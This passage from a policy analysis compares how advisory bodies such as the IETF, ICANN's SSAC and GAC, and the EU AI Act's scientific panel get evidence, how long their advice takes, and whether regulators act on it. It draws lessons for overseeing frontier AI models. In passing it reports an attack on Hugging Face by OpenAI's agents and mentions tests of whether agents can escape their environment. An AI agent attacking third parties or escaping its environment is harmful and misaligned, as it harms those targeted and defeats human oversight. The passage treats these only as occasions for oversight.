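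A right to demand documents also helps only if officials know what to ask for. ICANN's Board did not know about the economist's 2019 draft report, even though ICANN's legal department had seen it. An official in Brussels will find it even harder to guess what a developer in San Francisco measures.

### Four partial remedies

A multistakeholder body could appoint a cleared subgroup, with no developers' employees, to examine confidential evidence and report to the other members. ICANN does something like this when SSAC's liaison reads the directors' papers under conditions the Board sets. The other members would have to take the evidence on trust, but they could question the reasoning, for example by asking what result would have changed the subgroup's mind. Critics of the developers might trust the subgroup more if they had nominated some of its members. Governments could also clear the subgroup's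 members for classified information, but security agencies, which have their own interests, would then have a say in who serves.

**Published summaries with reasons for redaction** burden developers less. METR's November report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed, and the company under review made the final decision on redactions. A regulator or a judge could settle disputes instead. Redactions could also expire after a year or two, when the details would be less useful to competitors. Later disclosure would come too late for the original decision, but it would let people check whether the evaluator's judgement had been sound.

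A **legal right of access** does the most to end advisers' dependence on developers' goodwill, which worried METR in both of its investigations. Pre-release model testing in the US is formally voluntary, so Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. But legal access does not give the public more to read, and an official who reads a secret document may be less free to discuss it than METR was.

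**Protections for staff** in California and the EU were not designed for the routine conversations where private evaluators most need them, such as when an employee says that a chart leaves out the newest model. California's frontier AI law protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act through recognised channels. A regulator that appoints its own evaluators could ask legislators to protect employees who answer the evaluators' questions, while leaving developers free to discipline anyone who passes the same information to a competitor.

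## How long advice takes

Advisers who have seen the evidence still need time to agree on what it means. A regulator may have only a few weeks before a developer releases a model, but open bodies are known for taking years. The best data on their speed comes from the IETF, which keeps public records of almost every draft and email.

### Three years for a standard

An IETF document starts as a draft, which anyone can post. If a working group adopts it, members revise it until they have dealt with the objections, and the chair then makes a last call for comments. The whole IETF then has its own last call, the steering group reviews the text, and editors prepare it for publication in the Request for Comments (RFC) series.

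McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, studied 8,711 RFCs and 2.4 million emails. Among RFCs published since 2001, for which they had detailed timing records, the median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020. The RFCs didn't get longer, but they went through many more drafts.

In *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, Huitema (2021) traced the histories of 20 randomly chosen documents. Three had come through a separate channel that doesn't require the IETF's consensus. The other 17 took 1,200 days on average, or about three years and four months. They spent about 1,000 of those days in the working group, then between three and four months in final review and about the same in editing. The last step, in which authors check the edited text, took 39 days on average, although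 the IETF's name for it implies 48 hours.

Huitema also drew samples from earlier years. The median was 365 days in 1998, 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 in 2018. The samples are small, but they suggest that most of the IETF's slowdown happened before 2008.

Figures for the years after 2020 are rougher. Huston (2024) said in an early 2024 talk, *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, that a document now takes "6 – 8 years", about four times as long as twenty years earlier. He didn't explain how he calculated this, and his charts have gaps, so it isn't good evidence that the time has doubled since 2020. His figures for unfinished drafts are easier to compare. Their average age rose by about a tenth, from two years and 17 days in August 2020 to 825 days in February 2024. *Behind the drafts* (Ramirez, 2025) analysed 6,971 email discussions of drafts between 2000 and 2023 and found that the IETF is having fewer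 of them and that more of the debate now comes late in a draft's life. Individual cases still fit the older averages. In *The "simple" 38 step journey to getting an RFC*, the engineer benjojo (2024) describes spending three and a half years on one document with two co-authors.

The slower process did include people from more places. McQuistin and colleagues found that North Americans fell from 75% of authors in 2001 to 44% in 2020, while Europeans rose from 17% to 40% and Asians from 6% to 14%. Africa and South America each still supplied only about 0.5%. Authorship also became more concentrated, with the ten most common employers accounting for 25.6% of authors in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020. Cisco was the most common employer throughout, with about 12% in 2020, followed by Huawei with 7.1%. Universities' share rose from 8.1% to 13.6%. So the extra time may have improved the standards, but it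 did not lead to broad representation.

### Why consensus is slow

One possible reason for the delay is that companies have more to gain or lose from a standard than they used to. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) tested this with IETF records from 1993 to 2003, when the Internet was becoming commercial. To separate commercial conflict from ordinary causes of delay, such as a slow chair or a hard technical problem, Simcoe used a control group of documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards. These go through the same steps, but companies have little reason to fight over them.

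Standards took 774 days on average and the other documents took 595. The gap was wider in working groups where more of the emails came from companies. Each extra percentage point of company participation added about 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Company participation in working groups grew by 30 points during the 1990s, which corresponds to about 234 extra days, or eight months. Other versions of the analysis gave between 5 and 12 days per point, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

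Simcoe also built a model of why people hold out. In each round, members try to improve their own designs. Whoever has the best one offers the others concessions, and that design becomes the standard only if everyone accepts. Let ω be the private benefit of having your own design chosen, and let γ be the value of a concession to the recipient for each unit of value the giver gives up. If ω is zero, nobody minds whose design wins, and the group stops when the likely improvement no longer justifies another round. The group also stops at the right time if γ is 1, because the winner can fully compensate the losers. But if ω is above zero and γ is below 1, the losers keep arguing after further delay has stopped being worthwhile, in the hope that their own design will win.

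Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* describes bargaining over standards as a war of attrition. It shows that letting a neutral person break deadlocks can improve the result, even if that person doesn't know which proposal is best. An advisory body on AI doesn't choose between competing designs, so it has one less source of conflict, but if it needed consensus to give advice, developers could still gain from delay.

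Researchers disagree about how much of the delay comes from having to fit in with earlier documents. By 2020, more than 30% of new RFCs updated or replaced an older one. In *Speed of the standards process*, Perkins (2023) blames the growing complexity of the network and the need to stay compatible with earlier standards. But the 2021 study, which he co-authored, found no strong correlation between its measures of complexity and the time a document took. Those measures may be crude, since a citation count is a poor measure of how hard it is to stay compatible with the cited document. The study also found that authors were dealing with many more people. The share who exchanged emails with more than 25 others in a year rose from 5.5% in 2000 to almost a quarter in 2015.

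Repeated review can also make people reluctant to fix mistakes. Huston (2020), in *The Making of an RFC in today's IETF*, describes a document he co-wrote to warn engineers that splitting data packets into fragments is unreliable. After 29 months, 22 revisions and reviews by at least five specialist teams, he still found errors in it. Correcting them properly would have sent the text back through the reviews, so the authors were tempted to leave them in. Huston thinks the IETF could have published something about as good within a month or two of the first draft and corrected it later. This is one frustrated author's account, but an advisory body could have the same problem if every change to its advice needed a new round of approval.

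A determined objector can add further delay. Even under rough consensus, a chair who is unsure whether the group has answered an objection will usually wait. The longest case in Huitema's sample was a proposal for password security that a working group adopted but could not agree to publish. The chairs set it aside in 2013, an official ended the attempt in 2016, and the author published it through the separate channel in 2019, six and a half years after his first draft.

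Documents in Huitema's sample spent much of their time waiting rather than being debated or tested. A document on CUBIC, a method for controlling network congestion, took more than three years, largely because the method was already in use and nobody was in a hurry. Another waited for most of 280 days because the steering group had to decide how to label an older document and no one was pushing for an answer. An eight-page specification was delayed by the search for a working group to take it, and some of the companies that had planned to use it lost interest. By contrast, the group that wrote TLS 1.3, which encrypts web traffic, spent nearly four years building trial versions, checking the design mathematically and fixing problems found in deployment. A regulator would want its advisers to spend time on that kind of work, but has no reason to accept the waiting.

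### Fourteen years between rounds of new domains

ICANN opened applications for new top-level domains in January 2012 and not again until 30 April 2026. Multistakeholder policy-making took up less than half of that time, though critics often cite the gap as proof that the process is slow.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Running the 2012 round and starting to review it | January 2012 to June 2014 | 29 |
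| Deciding which questions to reopen | June 2014 to December 2015 | 18 |
| Policy working group | December 2015 to January 2021 | 61 |
| Waiting for the Board's main decision | January 2021 to March 2023 | 26 |
| Writing the rules and building the systems | March 2023 to April 2026 | 37 |

ICANN set up a discussion group in 2014 to list the lessons of the 2012 round, and began the formal policy process at the end of 2015. Anyone could join the working group, and more than 200 people did (Petillion, 2021, *New gTLD Subsequent Procedures PDP WG Final Report*). The group took five years to produce a final report, even though the 2007 policy stayed in force wherever members didn't agree to change it.

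The Board took another two years to make its main decision. CircleID's *ICANN Board Takes Steps to Launch Next Round of New gTLDs* (2023) reports that the Board adopted 98 recommendations in March 2023 and left 38 pending. ICANN's staff then had to turn the policy into a rulebook with help from the community. ICANN (2024) planned two years for this and at least another year to get its systems ready. ICANN (2023) also had to leave at least four months between publishing the rulebook and accepting applications, so that people who hadn't followed the process had time to prepare.

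The implementation stage finished roughly on schedule. Domain Incite, a news site for the domain industry, noted in 2023 that the Board seemed to have set the launch date, because the draft plan cited its wish to open the round by May 2026. ICANN met that date a day early. Implementation is easier to schedule than a policy argument, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but a firm date from someone with authority probably helped.

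Applications for the round closed on 12 August, but final decisions may not come until the end of the decade, according to CircleID's *ICANN Opens New gTLD Applications for First Time Since 2012*.

A small group of experts was slow too. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) missed the deadline for commenting on the working group's draft report. It sent its comments directly to the Board the following February, citing a lack of time and problems that went beyond the report (SSAC 2021). Its second study of name collisions arrived more than six years after the Board asked for it. These delays count against the idea that a body is slow mainly because it has too many members. SSAC had a few dozen members and didn't have to satisfy any interest group, but the questions were broad and its members are volunteers.

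### Standards for AI

The European Union has already let a legal deadline depend on a standards committee. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. A company that follows such standards is presumed to meet the parts of the law they cover.

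The work went to a joint committee called JTC 21, whose members come from national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. Experts draft each text, national bodies comment and vote on it, and the drafters must then resolve the comments. JTC 21 also had to start before legislators finished the Act, which became law only in August 2024.

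The committee missed the April 2025 deadline. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up its work. The measures let a small group finish the most delayed drafts and let a standard that passed its first national vote skip the usual final one. The two organisations hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The shortcuts show how much of the timetable was procedural, but skipping the final vote also takes away one of the national bodies' chances to object.

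The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, partly because the standards were not ready. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were also delayed because companies had lobbied for more time and some countries had been late to appoint the authorities that would enforce them.

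JTC 21's standards deal with high-risk uses, not frontier models as such. For general-purpose models, the Commission relied on the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months. When a regulator can't act until a committee reaches consensus, the committee's slowest members control the regulator's timetable. Advice can delay a regulator in this way only if the law makes the regulator wait for it.

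The IETF tried to move faster on a narrower AI problem. Website owners want a standard way to say whether AI developers may use their pages, for example to train a model. In early 2025 the IETF created a working group called AI Preferences and gave it until August to finish two documents, one defining a vocabulary for these preferences and the other explaining how to attach them to a page. The schedule was very optimistic, since the fastest standard in Huitema's sample had taken 327 days.

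The group missed the date and was still arguing about the vocabulary in early 2026. Publishers, search companies and AI developers disagreed about which uses a website owner should be able to refuse separately. Search was especially hard to define because search engines now use AI to write answers as well as list links. Engineers could settle the signal's format fairly easily, but the definitions affected who would have to pay whom. While the debate continued, publishers and web companies launched a rival format for licensing terms in September 2025, and the network company Cloudflare introduced its own signals for the sites it serves.

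### Advice in a week

Advisers can work much faster when they don't have to produce a text that everyone will follow. On 15 September 2003 Verisign, which runs .com and .net, began answering lookups of unregistered names with the address of Site Finder, a Verisign page with search links and advertising. Until then, those lookups had returned an error.

Many programs relied on the error, though replacing it may have looked helpful to someone who had mistyped a web address. Some spam filters rejected email from domains that did not exist, but now every .com and .net domain seemed to exist. Email sent to a mistyped domain went to a Verisign server before it bounced. Within days, network operators were installing software to block the change, so the same lookup could give different answers in different places.

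ICANN asked Verisign on 19 September to suspend Site Finder, and Verisign refused. On 22 September, a week after the launch, SSAC advised that the change had weakened the Internet's stability and called on Verisign to suspend the service voluntarily. ICANN threatened on 3 October to enforce its contracts, and Verisign switched the service off the next day, under protest. SSAC held two public meetings in October, heard Verisign's case and published its full report in July 2004, 298 days after the launch.

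SSAC already existed, so nobody had to choose members or argue about a mandate. Its members ran networks and name servers and could see the effects without asking Verisign for data. The question was narrow, and Verisign could easily reverse the recommended change if the advice was wrong. SSAC could also give a short opinion first and the full reasoning later, whereas the IETF would have had to agree on a final text.

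The drawback of acting quickly was that Verisign didn't get a proper hearing until after it had switched the service off. It sued ICANN in 2004, arguing among other things that ICANN had exceeded its powers. SSAC was able to test its first opinion against Verisign's evidence in the full report, and it reached much the same view.

In 2018 SSAC had to answer a harder question by a deadline. ICANN wanted to replace the main cryptographic key that lets computers check answers from the domain name system. It had postponed the change in 2017 after data suggested that some networks were not ready and might lose access to the Internet. In May 2018 the Board asked SSAC and two other committees for advice by August. SSAC answered after about 100 days, roughly ten days late. It saw no reason within its remit to delay the change further, but five members dissented and explained why. If SSAC had needed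 all its members to agree, it might still have been debating in October, when ICANN made the change. Few networks had trouble.

Secrecy has also let people move fast. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to plant false answers in many of the world's name servers, which would have let an attacker redirect people to fake websites. Sixteen engineers met privately at Microsoft at the end of March, agreed on a fix, and coordinated its release by many software makers on 8 July. The IETF published a document on the defence the following January. Discussing the flaw on an open mailing list would have revealed it to attackers before anyone could repair it. Advisers who learn that an unreleased AI model can find such flaws would have the same reason to keep their discussions to a small group.

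In all of these cases, the experts worked quickly without skipping the technical work, but they already understood the system, and most of the evidence was available to them when they started. Advisers on a frontier model would often have to spend part of their time negotiating for access, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

### Measured against model releases

Dividing the number of days that advice takes by the number of days between model releases gives a rough comparison of these timescales with the pace of AI. The calculation uses public dates and does not come from a study. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, then versions 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, the last on 16 April 2026. That is four new versions in 329 days, or about one every 82 days.

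| Process | Days | Days divided by 82 |
|---|---|---|
| IETF document published in 2020 (median) | 1,170 | 14.3 |
| IETF document published in 2001 (median) | 469 | 5.7 |
| SSAC's full report on Site Finder | 298 | 3.6 |
| SSAC's advice on the cryptographic key | about 100 | 1.2 |
| METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic | 77 | 0.9 |
| SSAC's first advice on Site Finder | 7 | 0.1 |

If advisers worked at the IETF's 2020 pace, Anthropic would have released about fourteen newer versions before they finished advising on the first, and five even at the IETF's 2001 pace.

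The ratio depends heavily on which releases count. Some new versions are only slightly better than the last, and counting only large improvements would lengthen the gap between releases and lower the ratio. For a regulator that oversees several developers, releases come closer together, which raises the ratio. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so three leading developers released new models within 23 days.

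Even when the ratio is below 1, advice can arrive too late, because the advisers may finish before the next model comes out but weeks after the current one went on sale. To influence a release, they have to finish between the day they get access to the model and its planned launch. Only the first Site Finder opinion was fast enough for a window of a week or two, and SSAC could write it that quickly because the damage was already visible. Before a release there may be no visible damage, so the advisers would have to run tests.

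Some advice can take longer without losing its value. A method for checking whether test agents can escape their environment may remain useful through several models, and so may a definition of a serious incident. The International AI Safety Report reduces delay with short updates between its yearly editions. A regulator could give less urgent questions to a broad group and urgent ones to a small panel, as long as the panel didn't have to wait for the broad group.

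## Whether decision-makers act on the advice

A regulator can get sound advice in good time and still do what it had already planned. Its decision may also match the advice by coincidence, so outsiders need more than a match to tell whether the advice influenced the decision.

Four questions can test whether decision-makers act on advice. Did they ask for or receive it before deciding? Was it published? Did they respond to it with reasons? Did anything then change because of it?

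Strictly speaking, advice has influence only if it changes a decision. It must arrive early enough to do so, and outsiders can check whether it did if the advice is published and decision-makers give reasons for their response. Secret advice can work too, as it did in 2008 when sixteen engineers privately agreed on a fix for the world's name servers. But if officials ask for advice after they have decided, keep it to themselves and reply without reasons, they are using it to make their decision look legitimate. When ICANN removed the .org price caps, it asked for comments too late, because its staff had received the "all clear" a month earlier.

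The best evidence that advice changed a decision is a draft, budget or public commitment from before the advice arrived, which shows what decision-makers had planned. Counting accepted recommendations is much weaker evidence, because advisers who want a good record can recommend only what the regulator already likes. Nearly all their advice will then be accepted without having any effect. Advisers can also have influence that leaves no record, when officials drop a bad plan because they expect their advisers to object.

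### Governments' advice and the .amazon dispute

Among ICANN's advisers, governments have the strongest position, because the Board can reject consensus advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) only with a 60% vote and must then try to negotiate a solution. ICANN's bylaws now require every advisory committee to give a written rationale for its advice. Governments did not have to give one during their best-known dispute with the Board.

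In April 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to run .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents. Brazil and Peru objected that a private company would control the name of a region that eight countries share, and that nobody could then use the domain to protect and promote the region. ICANN's rules protected a list of geographic names that did not include .amazon, and the application scored 41 out of 41 in ICANN's initial review. In January 2014 an independent expert rejected a formal objection on behalf of the region's people. He found no evidence that the company's use of the name over nearly two decades had harmed them, and noted that .amazonia would probably be available. But he wrongly believed that Brazil and Peru had stopped objecting.

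In July 2013 ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) advised, without giving reasons, that Amazon's applications should not proceed. The GAC could reach consensus because the United States, which had resisted, agreed to stay neutral. In May 2014 a committee acting for ICANN's Board followed the advice and refused the applications. Since Amazon had passed ICANN's own review and defeated the formal objection, the governments almost certainly changed the result.

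Amazon took ICANN to independent review and won. In ICDR's *Final Declaration* (2017), a majority of the three arbitrators found that the Board should have given the advice of the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) a strong presumption but had treated it as conclusive. The Board had to explain its decision even though the GAC did not have to explain its advice, and the arbitrators could find no well-founded public policy reason in the documents the Board cited. They also found that the GAC had ignored basic fairness by not letting Amazon submit a written statement.

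The case shows that advice can both determine a decision and shield decision-makers from blame for it. The Board avoided a difficult judgement by citing its advisers, who had given it no argument for their advice.

When the Board asked for the governments' reasons in October 2017, the GAC advised it to keep helping the two sides negotiate. The following March the GAC said it had nothing to add. ICANN's chief executive spent more than a year on the talks. The eight countries wanted a share in governing the domains, including a chance to object to names that touched on their sovereignty and culture. In its final offer, in April 2019, Amazon offered them nine names in each domain for non-commercial use and said it would block up to 1,500 terms important to the region's heritage. It also proposed a joint steering committee, which the countries complained could only make suggestions.

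The Board accepted Amazon's offer in May 2019. According to ICANN's *Consideration of Amazon Corporation's Proposal on ACTO Member States Continuing Concerns* (2019), the Board saw no public policy reason to stop the applications and considered that it had complied with the later advice to support negotiations. On this reading, the Board was not rejecting advice, so the rules for rejection did not apply. Several governments were unhappy, and the GAC asked the Board to explain. The GNSO Council (2019), which makes policy for generic domains, saw "little harm" in that request.

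The governments delayed Amazon by about seven years and won some concessions, but did not get a share of control. They had this much leverage even without stating an argument, because the Board was reluctant to overrule them. btw.media's *GAC Advice and the Governmental Veto That Is Not Called One* attributes this reluctance to the problems that accumulate when the Board refuses, including delay, repeated explanations, diplomatic friction and the risk that governments will pursue the same policy through their own laws. The Board can still refuse, as it did in 2011 when it approved .xxx, a domain for pornography, despite governments' objections.

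The GAC also used this power sparingly. An ICANN executive testified in the Amazon case that the GAC had given advice on fewer than 20 of more than 1,900 applications. If technical advisers could force a regulator to negotiate over every model, the regulator would face a much heavier burden and might defer to them, as the Board deferred to governments.

### The register of security advice

ICANN's Board must answer its Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) with reasons, but doesn't have to negotiate. It tracks each recommendation in a public list, the Action Request Register. ICANN's *Recommendations to the Board* describes a process with five phases:

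1. Staff acknowledge the advice.
2. They make sure they understand it, usually by restating it and sending their version to the committee.
3. Staff evaluate the advice and the Board considers it.
4. Staff carry out whatever the Board has accepted.
5. ICANN closes the item.

SSAC's 2024 advice on name collisions passed through the first three phases in about four months. Many other items end at the second phase. In its register for the end of 2021, ICANN repeatedly notes that a document requires no Board action, often because SSAC was commenting on another group's draft (ICANN, 2021).

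The July 2026 version of ICANN's register, *Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) Advice*, lists 42 closed documents from November 2010 to October 2016. It gives dates but no totals, so readers have to calculate completion figures themselves. Based on those dates, the median time from issue to closure was about 22 months. Twelve documents closed within six months, but eight took more than ten years. The slowest, a report on expanding the root zone, took fourteen years.

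These figures measure how long ICANN took to finish its paperwork, which can differ greatly from how it treated the advice:

| SSAC document | Time to closure | What ICANN did |
|---|---|---|
| Report on queries for non-existent domains, 2010 | 10½ years | Refused the three riskiest names three years before closing the item |
| Comment on a plan for name collisions, 2014 | 54 days | Rejected advice to widen the grounds for an emergency response |
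| Comments on the draft policy for new domains, 2021 | About 4 years | Was still reviewing seven recommendations in 2023 |
| Comments on the draft rules for testing names, 2025 | 1 day | Fixed most of the problems the following January |

ICANN closed one document in a day and largely followed it later. It rejected part of another and closed it within two months. Some closing dates also reflect occasional administrative clean-ups. For example, ICANN closed five documents issued between 2010 and 2017 on the same day, 17 December 2024.

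Advice can also stall without anyone rejecting it. In 2023 ICANN paused an upgrade to the service that gives researchers and others access to lists of registered domains, because the Board had prioritized a different system. ICANN's list of outstanding items shows that the pause held up SSAC's recommendations for the service. A regulator could likewise accept safety advice in principle but never assign staff to carry it out.

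In January 2021, a review team drawn from ICANN's community made 63 recommendations on the organization's security and stability. Six months later, according to ICANN's *SSR2 Review*, the Board approved 13, rejected 16 and left 34 pending. Outsiders can use this record to ask about each rejected or pending recommendation by number. The low number of approvals doesn't prove that the Board neglected security, since some proposals may have been costly or poorly defined.

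In 2018 ICANN hired outside reviewers to assess SSAC. *Independent Review of the ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee* (Hershkop, Llop and colleagues, 2018) reported that people widely regarded the committee as very important to ICANN's mission. The reviewers recommended that the advice register show more clearly what had happened to each piece of advice, and that SSAC check regularly and ask the Board about anything left unanswered. They also thought SSAC could make its advice easier to act on by numbering every recommendation, adding a plain summary and planning around the Board's timetable. For some urgent questions they proposed a "quick look" that would set out differing opinions instead of waiting for consensus.

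ICANN therefore does well on publication in its handling of SSAC's advice, and usually on giving reasons. Whether the advice changed the Board's decisions has to be judged case by case, because the register doesn't record what the Board intended before it received the advice. The strongest example of change is still name collisions, where ICANN refused three names that companies had paid to apply for.

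### Twenty years of the Internet Governance Forum

Nobody is required to respond to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), whose recent annual meetings have ended with published "messages" that summarise the discussion of each main theme.

Huston points out that the IGF began as a way to postpone a decision. At the World Summit on the Information Society, the United States refused to discuss changing its oversight of the root zone, so governments agreed to keep talking about the principles instead. The IGF did not settle the matter. India, Brazil and South Africa proposed a UN committee on Internet policy in 2011, and in 2013 ICANN, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the regional address registries called on the United States to step back. Huston attributes the US handover of its oversight role in 2016 to the disclosures about US surveillance. He writes that if the IGF existed to resolve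 that dispute, its main purpose also ended in 2016.

Its defenders say that it influences decisions indirectly, because officials and engineers learn from one another, make contacts and go home with ideas they later use. Huston, though a critic, partly agrees. Defenders also say that contacts made there helped to set up Internet exchange points in Africa, where local networks can swap traffic without sending it abroad. But the Internet Society and others were already promoting these exchanges, so some would probably have opened anyway.

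A human rights coalition that formed at the IGF wrote a charter of rights for the Internet. Its members say the charter influenced a guide to the rights of Internet users that the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, published in 2014. This is one of the easier claims to trace, since researchers could compare the two texts and ask the guide's drafters what they had used. Even if the claim is correct, the effect is modest, because the guide restated existing rights and created no new ones.

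Even supporters want the forum to achieve more. In CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF* (2026), Concettina Cassa and Anriette Esterhuysen call for more timely outputs and for policymakers to use them more. They also want the forum to stay open and free of negotiation. Their article draws on discussions in a strategy group of the forum's advisory body.

The UN General Assembly gave the IGF a permanent mandate in December 2025, which shows that governments want the forum to continue. The mandate is weaker evidence that they act on what they hear there, because they give up little by supporting a forum that cannot bind anyone. It also ends the periodic renewals, which gave sceptics an occasion to ask for results. The same resolution may provide a better test, since it calls on UN bodies to take the forum's outcomes into account. If an agency changed a draft in response to one of the IGF's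 messages and said so, that would be a documented case of the forum influencing policy.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives independent experts a formal way to alert the regulator. Its scientific panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. It can also do so if it thinks a model meets the criteria for systemic risk, a classification that would put stricter duties on the developer. An alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

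The Commission can investigate and, if necessary, order the developer to act. If the panel lacks evidence, it can ask the Commission to request information from the developer. The Commission's rules of March 2025 allow the panel up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

This is a strong position on timing, because an alert can start an investigation rather than arrive when one is nearly over. The panel's position is weaker on publication and reasons. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert and must inform a board of national representatives of the measures it takes, but it does not have to publish the alert or explain a decision to do nothing. On paper, ICANN's Board therefore owes more to its security advisers than the Commission owes to this panel.

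No alert seems to have become public by early December 2026. The panel may have seen no reason to send one or may have sent one in confidence, or its members may have raised their concerns informally. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July would have been an obvious occasion for an alert. Without a public record, outsiders can't tell whether the panel gave no warning or the Commission received one and didn't act on it.

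The Act puts stakeholders in a separate advisory forum, with members from industry, start-ups, civil society and universities. The forum can give opinions when the Commission asks, and it must publish a yearly report. This is close to what supporters of expert panels prefer, but the Act does not require the Commission to answer the forum's opinions either.

### American advisers who lost their posts

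In the United States, some advisers on AI and computer security lost their positions before anyone could judge their influence. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security created a 22-member Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, academics and public officials. In November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on who should be responsible for the safe use of AI in essential services such as power and water. Two months later, on the first day of the new administration, the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees.

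The same order removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and security experts from private companies investigated major computer attacks. That board could more plausibly claim to have influenced decisions. In April 2024 it reported that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read senior US officials' email, and it called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft's president told Congress in June that the company accepted responsibility and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it.

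Microsoft had announced a security programme the previous November, so it might have made some of these changes anyway. But it expanded the programme after the board published its report in full, and it responded to the report publicly. The board could not punish Microsoft, but the company had large government contracts to protect. When the board's members lost their posts, they were investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

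The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The institute had run a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups, but its most visible effect on a product came from its own testers. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

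The advice fairly clearly led to change, since OpenAI could not have fixed flaws it didn't know about. But the company had every reason to want them fixed, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to advice to delay a profitable model.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether independent experts take part, what they advise, or whether their advice has led a developer to change a release.

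US law requires many federal advisory committees to announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their papers available. These rules do not cover an agency's own staff or, generally, a company that the agency hires to run tests. A government can therefore get better technical advice from testers than from a committee while leaving less for the public to examine.

### The UN Global Dialogue

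The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN's scientific panel presented its findings there, but participants had no decision to make about any model or developer. The meeting's written result was an 18-page summary, published on 8 September by the co-chairs, ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia.

In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij reports that child protection was a recurring theme in the summary. He expects the next co-chairs to work towards common understandings on AI governance priorities before the second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. He also thinks that including every country will make it harder to agree on anything of substance.

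The statements in Geneva support him. EJIL: Talk! reports that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on international human rights law, while Japan, Turkey, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights in their statements. Participants often called for coordination but offered few ideas about where governments should deal with risks to peace and security. Access to AI for countries that lack it seemed the subject most likely to produce commitments.

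The Dialogue currently gives a frontier AI regulator a published account of what governments want, but nobody is required to respond to it. It is too early to say that the Dialogue has had no influence. In 2027, it would be useful to check whether any government reports having changed a law, a budget or a testing practice because of the first meeting.

### A voluntary framework for synthetic media

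Companies can also ask for advice without government involvement. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a nonprofit where they could work with outside groups. It now has more than 120 partner organisations, most of them from civil society. The companies contribute money, foundations supply a growing share of the budget, and public-interest groups pay nothing.

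One of its projects is a framework for synthetic media, meaning realistic images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. The framework covers consent, disclosure and harmful uses, with separate guidance for tool builders, content creators and distributors. In *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) counts 18 institutions that took part in the framework or in an earlier project overseeing a Facebook contest for deepfake-detection software. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS.

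Leibowicz interviewed 13 people from these institutions and ten policymakers in Europe and North America who had not taken part. She found that trust among the participants mattered a great deal, and that labels on AI content give audiences only limited help. She had worked on both projects, which gave her good access but also a stake in them. Seven of the 13 participants came from industry, and several other people declined because of constraints from their employers.

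The interviews are good evidence of what people learned, but not of whether the companies did anything differently. To test this, a researcher could compare how products labelled AI content before and after each company adopted the framework, and include companies that never adopted it. Even then, the framework's effect would be hard to isolate. Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and the New York Times had already started work on a technical standard for recording where an image came from. In July 2023 large AI companies promised the White House they would develop ways to mark AI content, and the EU's AI Act made some labelling compulsory.

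The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change the attitudes of member companies. The partnership released its synthetic media framework later, in 2023. Companies that support the framework have since published case studies on how they apply it. Outsiders can check these, although each company picks its own example.

### Whether talk changes norms

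Defenders of these voluntary bodies can reply that discussion influences decisions slowly. People hear an idea several times, begin to treat it as normal and, years later, write it into a law or a product. If so, a test that looks for a change soon after each piece of advice would miss most of the effect. This is plausible, but supporters could also use it to excuse any lack of results, because they can always ask for more time.

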